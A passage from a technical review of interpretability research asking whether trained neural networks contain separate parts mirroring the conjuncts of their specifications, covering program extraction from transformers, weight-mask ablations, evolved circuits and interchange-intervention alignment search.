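Huang and colleagues wanted to test the earlier RASP length generalization conjecture, which holds that if a short RASP program solves a task, a transformer trained on short inputs will also solve the task on longer ones. The conjecture is plausible because a RASP program uses the same instructions for any length. The reversal program, for example, works on 5 letters or 500. Memorized answers, or a separate rule for each position, would not cover inputs longer than those in training.

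Earlier comparisons across tasks showed that transformers tended to generalize where a short program existed, but not whether the networks actually ran such programs. The extractions make it much more likely that they do, at least for small transformers trained on a single task. Training checkpoints also support this. After 1,400 steps, one network that copied strings of unique symbols was 99.9% accurate at the training lengths but only 81% accurate on the longest inputs, and it couldn't be decompiled. By the end of training, it was 99% accurate on the longest inputs and the extraction worked.

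One exception is a language whose strings consist of 0s, 1s and 2s. A string is valid if its last symbol other than 2 is a 0, so 1022 is valid and 0122 isn't. Theory predicts that a dialect of RASP based on counting can't express this rule, and the network couldn't be decompiled, yet it handled every test length perfectly. Huang and colleagues suggest that their test strings may have been too easy. This explanation is reasonable, but it means that good results up to 150 tokens don't prove that a network has learned a rule for all lengths.

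### Whether the programs follow the specifications

A short program is easier to understand than a set of weights, but it need not have the specification's form. Nested brackets are a good example. Let "a" be an opening bracket and "b" a closing one. Huang and colleagues write the rule for nesting up to four levels deep as

(a(a(a(ab)\*b)\*b)\*b)\*

where the star means "repeat any number of times, including zero". Each level of the expression contains the next. A program that followed it would have to keep track of which level it was in.

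The extracted program has four lines and counts instead. It computes the shares of a's, b's and the marker that starts the string, and then applies three thresholds:

- "a" may come next if the a's outnumber the b's by less than four times the number of start markers.
- "b" may come next if there are more a's than b's.
- The string may end if there are equally many.

After "aabab", for example, the shares of a's, b's and the start marker are 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6. The difference between the shares of a's and b's is 1/6, which is less than 4/6, so another "a" is allowed. A "b" is allowed too, but the string can't end yet. The start marker occurs exactly once, so the network can use its share to measure how much one symbol counts for.

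The program has no separate part for each level of nesting. It fits another wording of the rule much better, "the number of open brackets never falls below 0, never exceeds 4, and is 0 at the end", which allows exactly the same strings. As with modular addition, whether the network mirrors its specification depends on which wording the engineer chose.

The programs recovered from networks trained on depths 2 and 12 were less tidy. They gave a's and b's unequal weights and needed extra operations to compensate. In the program for depth 12, one threshold operation wrongly discourages a second "a" after the first, and another operation overrides it. The network for depth 3 couldn't be decompiled. The networks differed in size as well as in the depth they were trained on, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause, but it shows that training on the same kind of rule doesn't reliably produce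 the same kind of program.

Sorting is another task where the extracted program doesn't follow the structure of the specification. A natural specification would require that the output contain the same numbers as the input and that each number be smaller than the next. The extracted program checks neither condition. At each step, it attends to the numbers in the input that are larger than the one it has just written, with most weight on the smallest of them, and outputs that one. For the input 12, 5, 8, it writes 5, then 8, then 12, and stops because no larger number is left. This procedure makes both conditions hold, but it has no part that an engineer could test for either one. The procedure also differs from the method that Lindner and colleagues compiled, which counts smaller numbers, and from the symbol counting that Weiss and colleagues inferred. Some of this variety comes from the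 setup, since Huang and colleagues' networks write their answers one number at a time.

Other programs do follow the cases of their specification. In one language, a string contains a's and b's, then a single "d", then b's and c's. The rule for the next symbol has two cases:

- Before the "d", the next symbol can be a, b or d.
- After it, the next symbol can be b or c, or the string can end.

The extracted program has a variable that records whether "d" has appeared and a table of the allowed symbols for each case. It agreed with the network on essentially every test input.

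The most direct evidence about conjuncts comes from a copying task in which single symbols can repeat but pairs of neighbors can't. Suppose a network has to copy 3, 7, 3, 5 and has written 3, 7, 3 so far. It can't just look for what followed a 3, because both 7 and 5 did. It has to find a position that meets two conditions:

- The symbol just before it is 3, the one the network has just written.
- The symbol two places before it is 7, the one the network wrote before that.

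Only the position of the 5 meets both, so the next symbol is 5.

After 3,300 training steps, one network had a separate selection for each condition and added their scores, so that the position meeting both stood out. Lindner and colleagues describe the same way of building "and", which closely mirrors the rule. With more training, the separate selections disappeared. The final network combined each symbol with the two before it into a single variable, with a separate entry for every possible triple, and then used one selection to compare triples. Accuracy was close to 100% at both stages, so training can produce a mirroring mechanism and later replace it without a visible change in accuracy. This is only one network, and the account of its final mechanism is less certain because the program recovered from the final network matched it on 91% of inputs, compared with 99% for the earlier version.

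A program that meets the 90% criterion can still disagree with the network on one input in ten, and those could be the unusual inputs that an engineer worries about. Replacing learned matrices with readable operations sometimes lowered agreement further, from 92% to 80% for one network on the interleaved strings and from 94% to 86% for one that counts upward between two numbers. Standard operations could replace only about a third of the selections in the published programs and a fifth of the neuron layers. A person has to interpret the numbers in the rest. Testing whether another program would fit equally well requires further interventions.

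### Python programs from recurrent networks

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, used a stricter standard on a different type of network. A recurrent network reads its input one item at a time and carries a list of numbers, called its hidden state, from each step to the next. This resembles a program with a loop and a few variables. Their method, MIPS, tries to write that program in Python:

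1. It searches for the smallest network that does the task with 100% accuracy.
2. It rewrites the weights in a simpler form that computes the same function, and rounds weights that are almost whole numbers.
3. It looks for clusters or a regular grid among the hidden states, and labels them with bits or whole numbers.
4. It searches for the simplest formulas that update these values and produce the output.

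MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, where a task counts as solved only if the Python program gets every test answer right. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 when asked to write programs from examples. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo didn't.

One of the tasks was adding binary numbers. The network's hidden states formed four tight clusters, which Michaud and colleagues interpret as the four combinations of an output bit and a carry bit. For example, when a column contains two 1s and receives no carry, the output bit is 0 and the carry bit is 1. The network passes its hidden state from one column to the next, so that state can hold the carry. This resembles the method taught in schools more closely than do the three-valued carries that Quirke and colleagues found in transformers that write the answer from left to right.

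However, the method favors neat results. There are 24 ways to assign two-bit labels to four clusters, and MIPS keeps the one that gives the shortest program. It also analyzes the smallest network that works, which may well be tidier than a typical one. The four clusters are real features of the network, but these results don't show how often larger networks organize addition the same way.

### What a failed extraction means

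A failed extraction is weak evidence that a network has no short program, because the method may have missed it. In the MIPS study, Michaud and colleagues removed every task on which their networks fell short of 100% accuracy, so the 30 networks that MIPS couldn't translate also got every test answer right. Some of them may have used clean procedures that MIPS couldn't find by searching for bits, whole numbers and simple formulas.

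Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method could miss a short program, for example if the network makes real use of layer normalization. They say this seems uncommon, because the linear assumption usually holds for networks that generalize to longer inputs. They see no reason to expect a short program from a network that doesn't generalize, so they treat a failure to extract one as a finding about the network rather than a defect of the method.

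That reply partly assumes the conjecture that the study set out to test. It is also hard to apply to the five languages on which the networks generalized but the extraction failed. The clearest example is bracket strings of depth 3, on which the network was perfectly accurate at every length tested. The extraction found counting programs for depths 2, 4 and 12, so depth 3 probably has a comparable program, although this network may have computed the answer in a way that depends on layer normalization.

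Huang and colleagues ran two checks that bear on the objection. In one, they kept the original layer normalization and only pruned connections. Most of the networks that had failed still needed a large share of their connections, which suggests that the linear assumption wasn't the only obstacle. In the other, they took six networks that were almost perfect at the training lengths but poor on the longest inputs, and looked for programs that matched them only at the training lengths. Three of the six could then be decompiled. Those three had a fairly simple mechanism for the inputs they handled well, and the original extraction failed because it also had to reproduce their errors on long inputs. For the other three, making layer normalization linear still eliminated nearly all agreement.

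A successful extraction is therefore good evidence that a network's behavior comes from a short program, but a failed one doesn't rule this out. A few lines of code are also much easier to check than weights, though any findings apply to the network only as far as the code matches its behavior. So far, extraction has succeeded only on small networks, each trained on one task. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model could be written as a short program, but plausible that one contains short programs for particular tasks. Their program for copying strings of unique symbols looks up what followed the current symbol earlier in the text, and other researchers have found attention heads in large language models that do the same.

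## Removing parts of a network to test for the conjuncts of a rule

Instead of trying to extract a program that describes everything a network does, researchers can check only whether a network trained on "condition 1 and condition 2" has a separate part for each condition. In the most direct version of this experiment, Lepori and colleagues trained networks on such rules, searched for the weights that compute one condition, removed them, and checked whether the network could still judge the other condition.

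### The odd-one-out task

In each example, the network receives four images and has to pick the one that breaks a rule. For the rule "one shape is inside the other and the two are in contact", three images meet both conditions and the fourth fails at least one. The network turns each image into a list of numbers and picks the image whose list is least similar to the rest. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

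The experiment used three conditions: whether one shape is inside another, whether the shapes touch, and whether the image contains the right number of shapes. Pairing these gave three rules. For each rule, Lepori and colleagues trained three copies of Resnet50, a standard image-recognition network, and three of a wider version, Wide Resnet50. All but one of the 18 networks got more than 99% of test examples right. Image transformers did not reach 90% accuracy on any rule, so the researchers left them out.

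They also ran the experiment on sentences, using a small language model called BERT-Small. One rule was "the subject is singular and the verb is singular", which "the senator to the side of the parents are young" breaks because its verb is plural. Another rule covered pronouns such as "herself" and the nouns they refer to. Both rules also had plural versions.

### Isolating one condition

A mask assigns a 1 or a 0 to every weight, where 1 keeps the weight and 0 removes it. Lepori and colleagues froze the trained network and then trained only the mask. Training works in small steps and can't jump between 0 and 1, so they gave each weight w an adjustable number s and had the network use

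w · σ(βs), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

They raised β during training until it reached 200. If s is 0.05, the weight is multiplied by 0.51 when β is 1 and by 0.99995 when β is 200. If s is −0.05, the multipliers are 0.49 and 0.00005. The mask therefore starts soft and ends up with values close to one or zero. A small penalty for every weight kept favors removing weights that aren't needed.

The researchers used different examples for each stage. For the rule about "inside" and "contact", they were:

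| Purpose | The three matching images | The odd image |
|---|---|---|
| Train the network | Inside and touching | Fails one or both conditions |
| Train the mask for "inside" | Inside, touching or not | Not inside, touching or not |
| Test "inside" | Inside and touching | Touching but not inside |
| Test "contact" | Inside and touching | Inside but not touching |

The weights that the mask keeps form a subnetwork. If the original network has separate parts for the two conditions, two predictions follow:

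1. The "inside" subnetwork, running alone, does better on the "inside" test than on the "contact" test.
2. When the researchers remove that subnetwork and keep everything else, the remaining network does better on the "contact" test.

A network that has learned only the conjunction, as the template view suggests, should show neither difference.

The first prediction isn't enough by itself, because a network can satisfy it and fail the second. The network from the first section computes the smaller of two numbers as x − ReLU(x − y) and outputs yes if the result is at least 3. Removing its second neuron leaves x, so the remaining subnetwork tests only whether x is at least 3. But the full network has no separate part for y. Removing the x neuron instead leaves −ReLU(x − y), which is never above zero, so the network outputs no for every input.

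### Clear separation in about half the tests

The first prediction held in all 16 combinations of architecture, rule and condition. The second held less often. After ablation, accuracy on the two conditions differed significantly in eight of the 16. For the image networks, the results were:

| Rule | Subnetwork removed | Resnet50 | Wide Resnet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside and contact | Inside | no clear difference | no clear difference |
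| Inside and contact | Contact | no clear difference | separate |
| Inside and number | Inside | separate | no clear difference |
| Inside and number | Number | separate | no clear difference |
| Number and contact | Contact | separate | separate |
| Number and contact | Number | no clear difference | no clear difference |

In BERT-Small, the difference was significant for the subject, the pronoun and the noun it refers to, but not for the verb. Each image result rests on at most three networks and each language result on six, so some of the negative results may just be due to too little data.

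For the rule about number and contact, removing the "contact" subnetwork largely spared "number" in both architectures, but removing the "number" subnetwork didn't clearly spare "contact". Lepori and colleagues suggest that the networks compute contact in a small, self-contained subnetwork and number more diffusely. Their weight counts fit this explanation poorly. In two of the three Resnet50 networks, the "contact" masks kept between 6 and 8.2 million weights, while the "number" masks kept fewer than 0.7 million. The "number" masks there covered every layer, and the "contact" masks covered only the last stage. Removing the "number" weights may therefore have damaged early processing that both conditions depend on, even if later layers compute the conditions separately.

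### What masks find in untrained networks

Because a mask is trained, it could create an ability that the network never had. To check this, Lepori and colleagues trained masks on networks with random weights. These masks also produced subnetworks that did better on one condition than on the other. In Resnet50, the subnetworks from trained networks were not significantly more selective than those from random ones. Confirming the first prediction therefore provides almost no evidence of separate parts in the image networks, so the case for them depends on the ablations.

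The ablations gave a clearer contrast. Removing a subnetwork from a random Resnet50 reduced accuracy on both conditions to chance. Three results from trained Resnet50 networks did not differ significantly from this pattern: both conditions of "inside and contact", and "number" in "number and contact". The same three show no clear difference in the table.

All four language results differed from the random networks, but that comparison was easy to pass. In a random BERT-Small, removing the subnetwork for one condition often did more damage to the other condition. The verb result differed significantly from this odd pattern, but not from zero.

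The method also favors finding separation. For each network and condition, the researchers tried 24 combinations of mask settings and kept the one that gave the largest difference after ablation on validation examples. They reused these settings for the random networks instead of running a separate search. The results therefore show how much separation one can find by searching hard for it, and the controls may understate how much of that separation comes from the search.

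Masks for the same condition can also differ. In one Resnet50 trained on "inside and number", three masks for "inside" overlapped by 96–99% in every layer, but three masks for "number" overlapped by only 13–52%. Quite different sets of weights could therefore be taken for the network's "number" part.

Despite these reservations, the experiment provides good evidence that ordinary training can produce separate parts for the conjuncts of a rule. Resnet50 separated both conditions of "inside and number", and BERT-Small separated both conditions of the pronoun rule. The networks received no reward for doing so, and the researchers didn't use weight decay.

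### The effect of pretraining

Lepori and colleagues repeated the language experiment with a BERT-Small pretrained on ordinary text. Its parts were more consistently separate, and the results varied less between runs. The subnetworks could also be much smaller. One subnetwork for "the subject is singular" used about 8,500 of 12.8 million weights, while the smallest one in the networks trained from scratch used about 324,000.

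Pretraining didn't help the image networks. In pretraining, they had learned to recognize altered versions of the same picture, using unlabeled pictures from the three rules' training sets. Text pretraining covers a far wider range of material, and predicting text requires a model to track singular and plural in many kinds of sentence. This may explain why text pretraining helped, but the experiment didn't test that.

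### The conditions must be named in advance

Researchers can use a mask to find a part for "inside" only if they think to look for one. If a network divides the task in another way, the test can show that the proposed parts are missing but not what the network has instead. Lepori and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that future methods should discover subnetworks without researchers specifying what to look for.

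*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) raises a further problem with learned masks. If a weight is irrelevant, removing half of it should be as harmless as removing all of it. Training a mask usually tests only complete removal, so the resulting subnetwork might fail when the other weights are only partly removed. If so, its success depends on exactly how the weights were removed, and it isn't a faithful account of the mechanism. This prediction is reasonable for learned masks in general, but it still needs testing on the networks described here.

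A negative result can be misleading too, because parts may lie along directions that don't match individual neurons. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, studied recurrent networks trained on 11 tasks. They focused on two that have nothing in common, responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. They scored how selectively each ablation damaged one task and spared the other:

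| What they removed | Networks with softplus neurons | Networks with tanh neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Individual neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Directions found by rotating the activations | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Directions that need not be perpendicular | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Softplus is a smooth version of ReLU, and tanh levels off at both ends. The tanh networks appear to have no separate parts when examined one neuron at a time, but removing the right directions separates the tasks fairly well. These are whole tasks rather than conjuncts of one rule. Still, a mask can only keep or remove individual weights, so some of the image networks that showed no clear difference might look more separate in other coordinates.

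### Separate parts without reuse

Lepori and colleagues built on an earlier study that used masks, *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020). In it, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber trained networks on a task with two cases, adding and multiplying two numbers modulo 100, with an extra input that selected the operation. The networks shared many weights between the operations in the input and output layers but fewer in the layers between, and multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition. When the researchers kept only the addition weights of a feedforward network, it tended to add even when the input selected multiplication.

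They then trained networks to compute two sums, a + b and c + d, each with its own inputs and outputs. The networks learned addition twice, whereas a programmer would write one addition function and use it twice. In a recurrent network, removing the weights for the first sum reduced its accuracy to 2% and left the second sum at 100%. In a feedforward network, the figures were 20% and 94%. The ablation test shows two clearly separate parts, but an engineer who checked one would learn nothing about the other, even though both do the same job.

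Csordás and colleagues suggest that reuse is hard to learn because the same weights must both carry information from one place to another and transform it. To share one adder, a network would need to bring both pairs of numbers to it in the same form, and ordinary training doesn't seem to favor this.

They found a related problem with a task that turns commands such as "jump twice" into "JUMP JUMP". They first trained networks on all kinds of command, then trained a mask on a subset in which "jump" never appeared in combination with other words. Other verbs did, and their combinations demonstrated every rule needed for "jump twice". But the mask removed almost half of the output-layer weights for "JUMP" in a recurrent network, and the remaining subnetwork did much worse on combinations with "jump". The network had apparently learned weights for particular combinations, even though general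 rules covered them.

Lepori and colleagues point out that this experiment looked for the weights behind a set of examples, rather than a subnetwork that performs one operation, such as "repeat". The two studies are therefore compatible. A network can have a part for a condition within one rule and still learn a second copy when the condition appears elsewhere.

### Why a correct solution often has no separate parts

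Simulated evolution is a simpler setting for studying what makes parts match conjuncts. In 2005, Kashtan and Alon evolved circuits of logic gates for goals such as "(X xor Y) and (Z xor W)", where "xor" means "exactly one of the two". The simulation repeatedly mutated the circuits and kept those that gave correct outputs most often. When the goal stayed the same, the circuits became accurate but had no separate module for each "xor".

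They then changed the goal from time to time, but always to another combination of the same parts, such as "or" in place of "and". The circuits now developed separate modules. A modular circuit can adapt to such a change by altering only the gates that combine the two results, while a non-modular circuit may need rewiring throughout. Kashtan and Alon suggest that changing goals push the population toward circuits that are only a few mutations away from good solutions to every goal.

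A circuit that follows the structure of its specification, with a separate part for each conjunct, can also need more gates than one that doesn't. *Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity* (2009) used the goal "(x equals y) and (w equals z)" and circuits made of NAND gates, which output 0 only when both inputs are 1. Evolution found a non-modular circuit with 11 gates, and no smaller correct circuit exists. The textbook modular design needs 12, with five for each test of equality and two for the "and".

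A second reason, given in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (2009), is that non-modular solutions far outnumber modular ones. Even when a simulation starts with a modular circuit, evolution soon moves away from it, because there are so many ways to connect two modules that at least one nearly always improves the circuit.

A fixed goal can still produce modules if connections are penalized. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (2013), networks evolved to solve problems made of several "xor" operations. Separate modules appeared in nearly every trial when each connection carried a penalty, and almost never without it. The penalty also improved performance. So pressure to economize can have opposite effects, since saving gates favored sharing between the conjuncts while saving connections favored keeping the operations separate.

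Mutation and selection are very different from gradient descent, so these results don't directly predict what a trained network will do. But they show that optimizing for accuracy alone does little to keep conjuncts separate. A network trained on one unchanging rule resembles the circuits evolved for a fixed goal, which makes the separation that Lepori and colleagues found more surprising.

### Fractured and entangled representations

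Kumar and colleagues argue that gradient descent toward a fixed target has a similar effect on networks. They call a representation fractured when a network splits one concept into disconnected copies, and entangled when things that should be independent affect each other. The opposite is a unified factored representation, which has one mechanism for each concept and keeps unrelated concepts apart. The networks with two adders are fractured but barely entangled. A network can mirror a single conjunction without being unified in this sense, but not if it is badly entangled, because then no one could disturb one conjunct without disturbing another.

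Kumar and colleagues' main evidence is the pair of networks that draw the same skull, one bred by people and one trained by SGD. They attribute the difference between the networks largely to the order in which features developed. The bred network's ancestors acquired left-right symmetry between about the 20th and 36th iterations, long before the picture looked like a skull, and later features built on that symmetry. The SGD network was trained directly on the finished picture. Evolution doesn't seem to be the decisive factor, because an earlier study that evolved networks toward fixed target pictures produced more bloated networks than people had bred for the same pictures.

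The SGD-trained network might contain neat parts along directions that don't match its neurons, as the tanh networks did. Kumar and colleagues checked for this by re-expressing the activations in other coordinates and by changing many weights at once in random directions. The SGD-trained network still looked disorganized, while random changes to the bred network still produced meaningful variations. These results make such hidden parts less likely, but Kumar and colleagues didn't search for separable directions as systematically as Saha and colleagues did.

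They also cite a study of a transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello. One of its learned rules was, in effect, "if A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's". This rule is a conjunction, but it covers one place on the board, whereas the written rules of Othello cover every line of squares. A network that combines conditions with "and" is therefore not necessarily using the specification's conditions.

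### Attempts to get less fractured networks

Several papers from 2026 test whether better-organized networks require human breeders. In one of them, *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, AI models that can interpret pictures did the breeding. The skull network they bred was much less fractured than the SGD-trained one, and its image still showed a skull after most changes to its weights. However, the network had no neat controls for features such as the mouth or the eyes.

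In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the wiring of a bred network, reset its other weights and trained it by gradient descent, and some of the symmetry returned. They also started with an ordinary trained network and repeatedly removed neurons that nearly duplicated others. This reduced one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and made its features more regular. Three standard pruning methods didn't produce this improvement. The best network depth also differed from picture to picture.

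Their score is the share of weights that can change while an AI model still recognizes the picture. This measures how robust the picture is to changes in the weights, which isn't quite the same as having separate parts, because a weight that contributes almost nothing would also count toward the score.

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, changed the training objective instead. They trained a second network to compress and reconstruct the first network's activations, and rewarded the first network for activations that compress well. This produced more symmetrical features in a network that draws a butterfly. In transformers learning division modulo 97, it reduced the number of steps before grokking about 12-fold with weight decay and more than 100-fold without it.

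Better-organized networks can also keep more of their behavior when retrained. Lehman and Stanley built networks by hand that compute y = |x| using a single representation of the symmetry, and compared them with ordinary trained networks. They repeatedly retrained both on positive inputs only, changing the slope and then changing it back. The hand-built networks preserved their behavior on negative inputs much better. When the slope changed too much, gradient descent broke the shared representation and the advantage disappeared.

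These methods encourage regularity, but a regular mechanism may not match a written specification. For example, the circular code for modular addition is highly regular but doesn't contain the two cases a programmer would write.

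## Swapping internal values to test for the parts of a rule

Interchange interventions can test a more precise claim than ablations, because a proposed algorithm predicts the exact answer the network should give after each swap. But it is hard to know which internal values to swap. Researchers have to search for the values that represent each part of the rule, and a flexible enough search will find them in almost any network.

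### From an algorithm to a score

Causal abstraction, the theory behind these tests, defines when an algorithm counts as an accurate simplified description of a network. Researchers use an alignment map to specify which of the network's internal values stand for which variables of the algorithm. They then compare two procedures. In one, they change some of the network's values, run the rest of the network, and translate the result into the algorithm's terms. In the other, they translate the change first, make it in the algorithm, and run the algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if both procedures give the same result for every input and every change that the map covers.

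*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this kind of agreement alone doesn't show where the network represents each variable. We need to know that to claim mirroring, so the alignment map must also give each variable its own part of the network.

Early studies looked for those parts by trying one group of neurons after another. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, replaced this with distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds the map by training:

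1. Write down an algorithm with intermediate variables, such as the results of two conditions.
2. Choose a layer of the trained network. A rotation matrix R describes the layer's activations in new coordinates, and each variable gets some of those coordinates.
3. Run the network on a base input and a source input. Copy one variable's coordinates from the source run into the base run, rotate back, and let the network finish.
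4. Make the same swap in the algorithm and compare the two answers.
5. Adjust R by gradient descent so that the answers agree more often. The network's own weights stay fixed.
6. Measure the share of swaps on which the answers agree. This is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

Step 3 amounts to

new activations = R⁻¹ [(1 − m) · R(base) + m · R(source)]

where m is 1 for the copied coordinates and 0 for the others.

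The rotation matters when a network stores two conditions on tilted axes, as in an example from the first section. One such network computes "p and q", where p and q are each 0 or 1. Its first neuron holds 0.94p − 0.34q, its second holds 0.34p + 0.94q, and it outputs yes if they add up to more than 1.8. Copying p from the input (1,1) into the input (0,1) should change the answer from no to yes. If we copy only the first neuron's value, the total is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the answer stays no. If we undo the 20-degree tilt, copy p and then rotate back, the total is 0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88, and the answer becomes yes. If we had searched only individual neurons, we would have wrongly concluded that the network has no part for p.

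### Two equalities in a small network

Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a task called hierarchical equality. The input is four objects, and the answer is true if both pairs match or neither does:

(w = x) = (y = z)

For example, (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, while (A, B, C, C) is false. The researchers represented each object as a list of random numbers and trained a network with three hidden layers. The network answered perfectly, even for objects it had never seen.

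The obvious algorithm computes the two equalities separately and then compares them. To test whether a network uses it, we could take the base input (A, B, C, C), where only the right pair matches, and copy in the value of "the left pair matches" from (D, D, E, F). Both pairs should then count as matching, so the answer should change from false to true.

Geiger and colleagues compared this algorithm with two others that also solve the task. One computes only the left equality as a separate step. The other carries the identity of the first object forward and does everything else at the end. With 16 neurons per layer and eight coordinates per variable, the best IIA was:

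| Proposed variables | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | 100% | 57% | 50% |
| Left equality only | 90% | 56% | 50% |
| Identity of the first object | 52% | 53% | 51% |

Chance is 50%. The first layer therefore seems to hold both equalities, and the network has presumably merged them into an answer by the last layer. Alignments restricted to whole neurons reached at most 73% for both equalities, so the rotation was necessary.

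A high score could still be misleading if the coordinates for "the left pair matches" held the two objects themselves and the network compared them later. Geiger and colleagues checked this by searching those coordinates for the identity of the first object. Swapping that identity worked only 51% of the time, so the network had apparently computed the equality and discarded the objects.

The same check gave the opposite result for a language model. Geiger and colleagues trained a version of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word. "A man is in a car" follows from "a man is in a taxi", but "not" reverses the direction. A simple program for this task has two cases:

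- If the sentence contains no negation, output the relation between the two words.
- If it does, output the reverse.

DAS found variables for the negation and for the word relation, with an IIA of 100% for the pair. But the coordinates for the word relation split into separate representations of the words, with an IIA of up to 98%. The model had stored these representations together, and DAS had matched the combination to the relation. A perfect IIA can therefore make it look as if the network has compared the words before it does so.

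The researchers computed these scores on the same swaps they used to train the rotations, which tends to inflate the scores. Later work on hierarchical equality found the same pattern across layers using held-out swaps.

### A language model and a price range

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They told it to answer yes if a price lay between two amounts, such as $1.30 and $8.55, and no otherwise. Prices ranged from $0.00 to $9.99. The two bounds were between $2.50 and $7.50 apart, because Alpaca made too many errors when the gap was smaller or larger. Alpaca answered 85% of the questions correctly without training on the task.

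The researchers tested four algorithms:

- **Lower bound.** Check whether the price is at least the lower bound. Everything else happens in the final step.
- **Both bounds.** Check the price against each bound separately, and output yes if it passes both checks.
- **Midpoint distance.** Find the midpoint of the range, and output yes if the price is no further from it than half the width of the range.
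- **Bracket identity.** Store the two bounds as a single item, and compare the price with it at the end.

All four give the right answer to every question, so only swaps can distinguish them. Suppose the base question asks whether $7 is between $2 and $6, and the source question asks whether $3 is between $1 and $5. The base answer is no. If Alpaca checks both bounds, copying the result of the upper-bound check from the source should change the base answer to yes. If Alpaca uses a midpoint, copying the source's midpoint of $3 should leave the answer at no, because $7 is $4 away and half the width of the base range is only $2. Copying the source's whole bracket should also leave it at no.

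DAS requires researchers to choose how many coordinates each variable gets, which is impractical when a layer has 4,096 of them. Wu and colleagues made this number trainable, using a soft boundary that gradually becomes sharp, much like the masks in the previous section. Where they found a match, each variable needed 5–10% of the coordinates. They searched seven of the 32 layers at each token from the start of the price onward and reported the best result:

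| Algorithm | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 90% | about 50% |
| Both bounds | 86% | about 50% |
| Midpoint distance | 70% | about 60% |
| Bracket identity | 72% | about 60% |

The algorithms always give the right answer and Alpaca doesn't, so its 85% accuracy is roughly the highest score to expect. Swaps can occasionally raise the score above that by correcting a mistake. The two algorithms based on boundary checks reached this level, while the other two scored only modestly above their baselines. The results of the checks were clearest around layer 10, shortly after Alpaca had read the price, and appeared again at the last token before the answer.

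Wu and colleagues also tested whether their alignments held up under new conditions:

- A rotation trained on the range from $5.49 to $8.49 scored 94% there and 95% on the range from $2.51 to $5.51. If its coordinates had recorded only whether the price was above $5.49, the second score should have been far lower.
- After the researchers added irrelevant text before the instruction, the alignment for both bounds still scored 83%.
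- It also scored 83% when Alpaca had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No".
- On 1,000 questions that Alpaca got wrong, the score was 71%. Alpaca probably performs the same checks on those questions and goes wrong somewhere else.

### What the price experiment shows about conjuncts

The instruction has two conditions, "at least the lower bound" and "at most the upper bound". The experiment is good evidence that Alpaca represented the result of each condition in a form that researchers could swap separately. The copied value can't just be the final answer. If the price is below the range in one question and above it in another, both answers are no, but copying the result of the lower-bound check from the second question into the first should change the first answer to yes. Alpaca formed these parts in response to a sentence of instructions, while the other networks in this report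 needed many training examples of one rule.

The evidence about how Alpaca combines the conjuncts is weaker. A price below the lower bound is also below the upper one, so no price fails both checks. Whenever a swap turns a failed check into a passed one, the correct answer becomes yes, so a swap that merely pushed Alpaca toward yes would produce the correct answer just as well as one that changed an input to a real "and". The example with x and y is a harder test, because (1,1) fails both conditions and should still get a no after we correct x. Rules whose conjuncts can fail together are better for testing whether a network combines them as specified.

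The experiment also tested only the algorithms that Wu and colleagues thought of. They say that an IIA of 100% would identify a correct causal structure, "though perhaps not the only correct abstraction". A low score wouldn't prove that a structure is absent, because Alpaca might represent the variable in a way that a rotation can't isolate.

### Several algorithms can fit one network

Tiny networks make it easier to study how many other explanations might fit. In the XOR network from the first section, for example, Méloux and colleagues found that two different algorithms both fit perfectly.

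This matters for mirroring because XOR has many specifications. Méloux and colleagues counted 56 formulas for it that use "and", "or" and "not" and are at most three levels deep. For example, XOR can be a rule with two conjuncts or a rule with two cases:

- At least one input is true, and the inputs are not both true.
- Either the first input is true and the second false, or the first is false and the second true.

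If formulas like these both get a perfect score on one network, an engineer who tried only the first would report that the network checks two conjuncts, and one who tried only the second would report that it distinguishes two cases.

Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect placement, and none had exactly one way to extract a circuit and read it as logic gates. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of such readings from 38 to 910,000. Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring the simplest explanation would solve the problem of having several, since rejecting a different algorithm just because it uses one extra component seems arbitrary.

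They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s. It had two layers of 128 neurons followed by three layers of three, and the narrow final part alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced its behavior. The problem is therefore less likely to be limited to logic gates, although the part they could search was still tiny.

### With unrestricted maps, every algorithm fits

The results also depend on which alignment maps researchers allow. Philosophers faced a similar problem decades ago when they asked what it takes for a brain or a machine to carry out a computation. If any translation between physical states and computational states is allowed, almost any physical system can count as performing almost any computation.

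Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate this problem with a circuit that solves a version of hierarchical equality. The circuit computes only two values, whether the left pair matches and the final answer. But we can define a new variable that is true when those two values are equal, which happens exactly when the right pair matches. Changing this variable while leaving the left equality alone means changing the final answer, as the algorithm with two equalities predicts. That algorithm therefore passes every swap test, although the circuit never computes the right equality as a separate step.

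Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a much more general result. If the alignment map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that meets five conditions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
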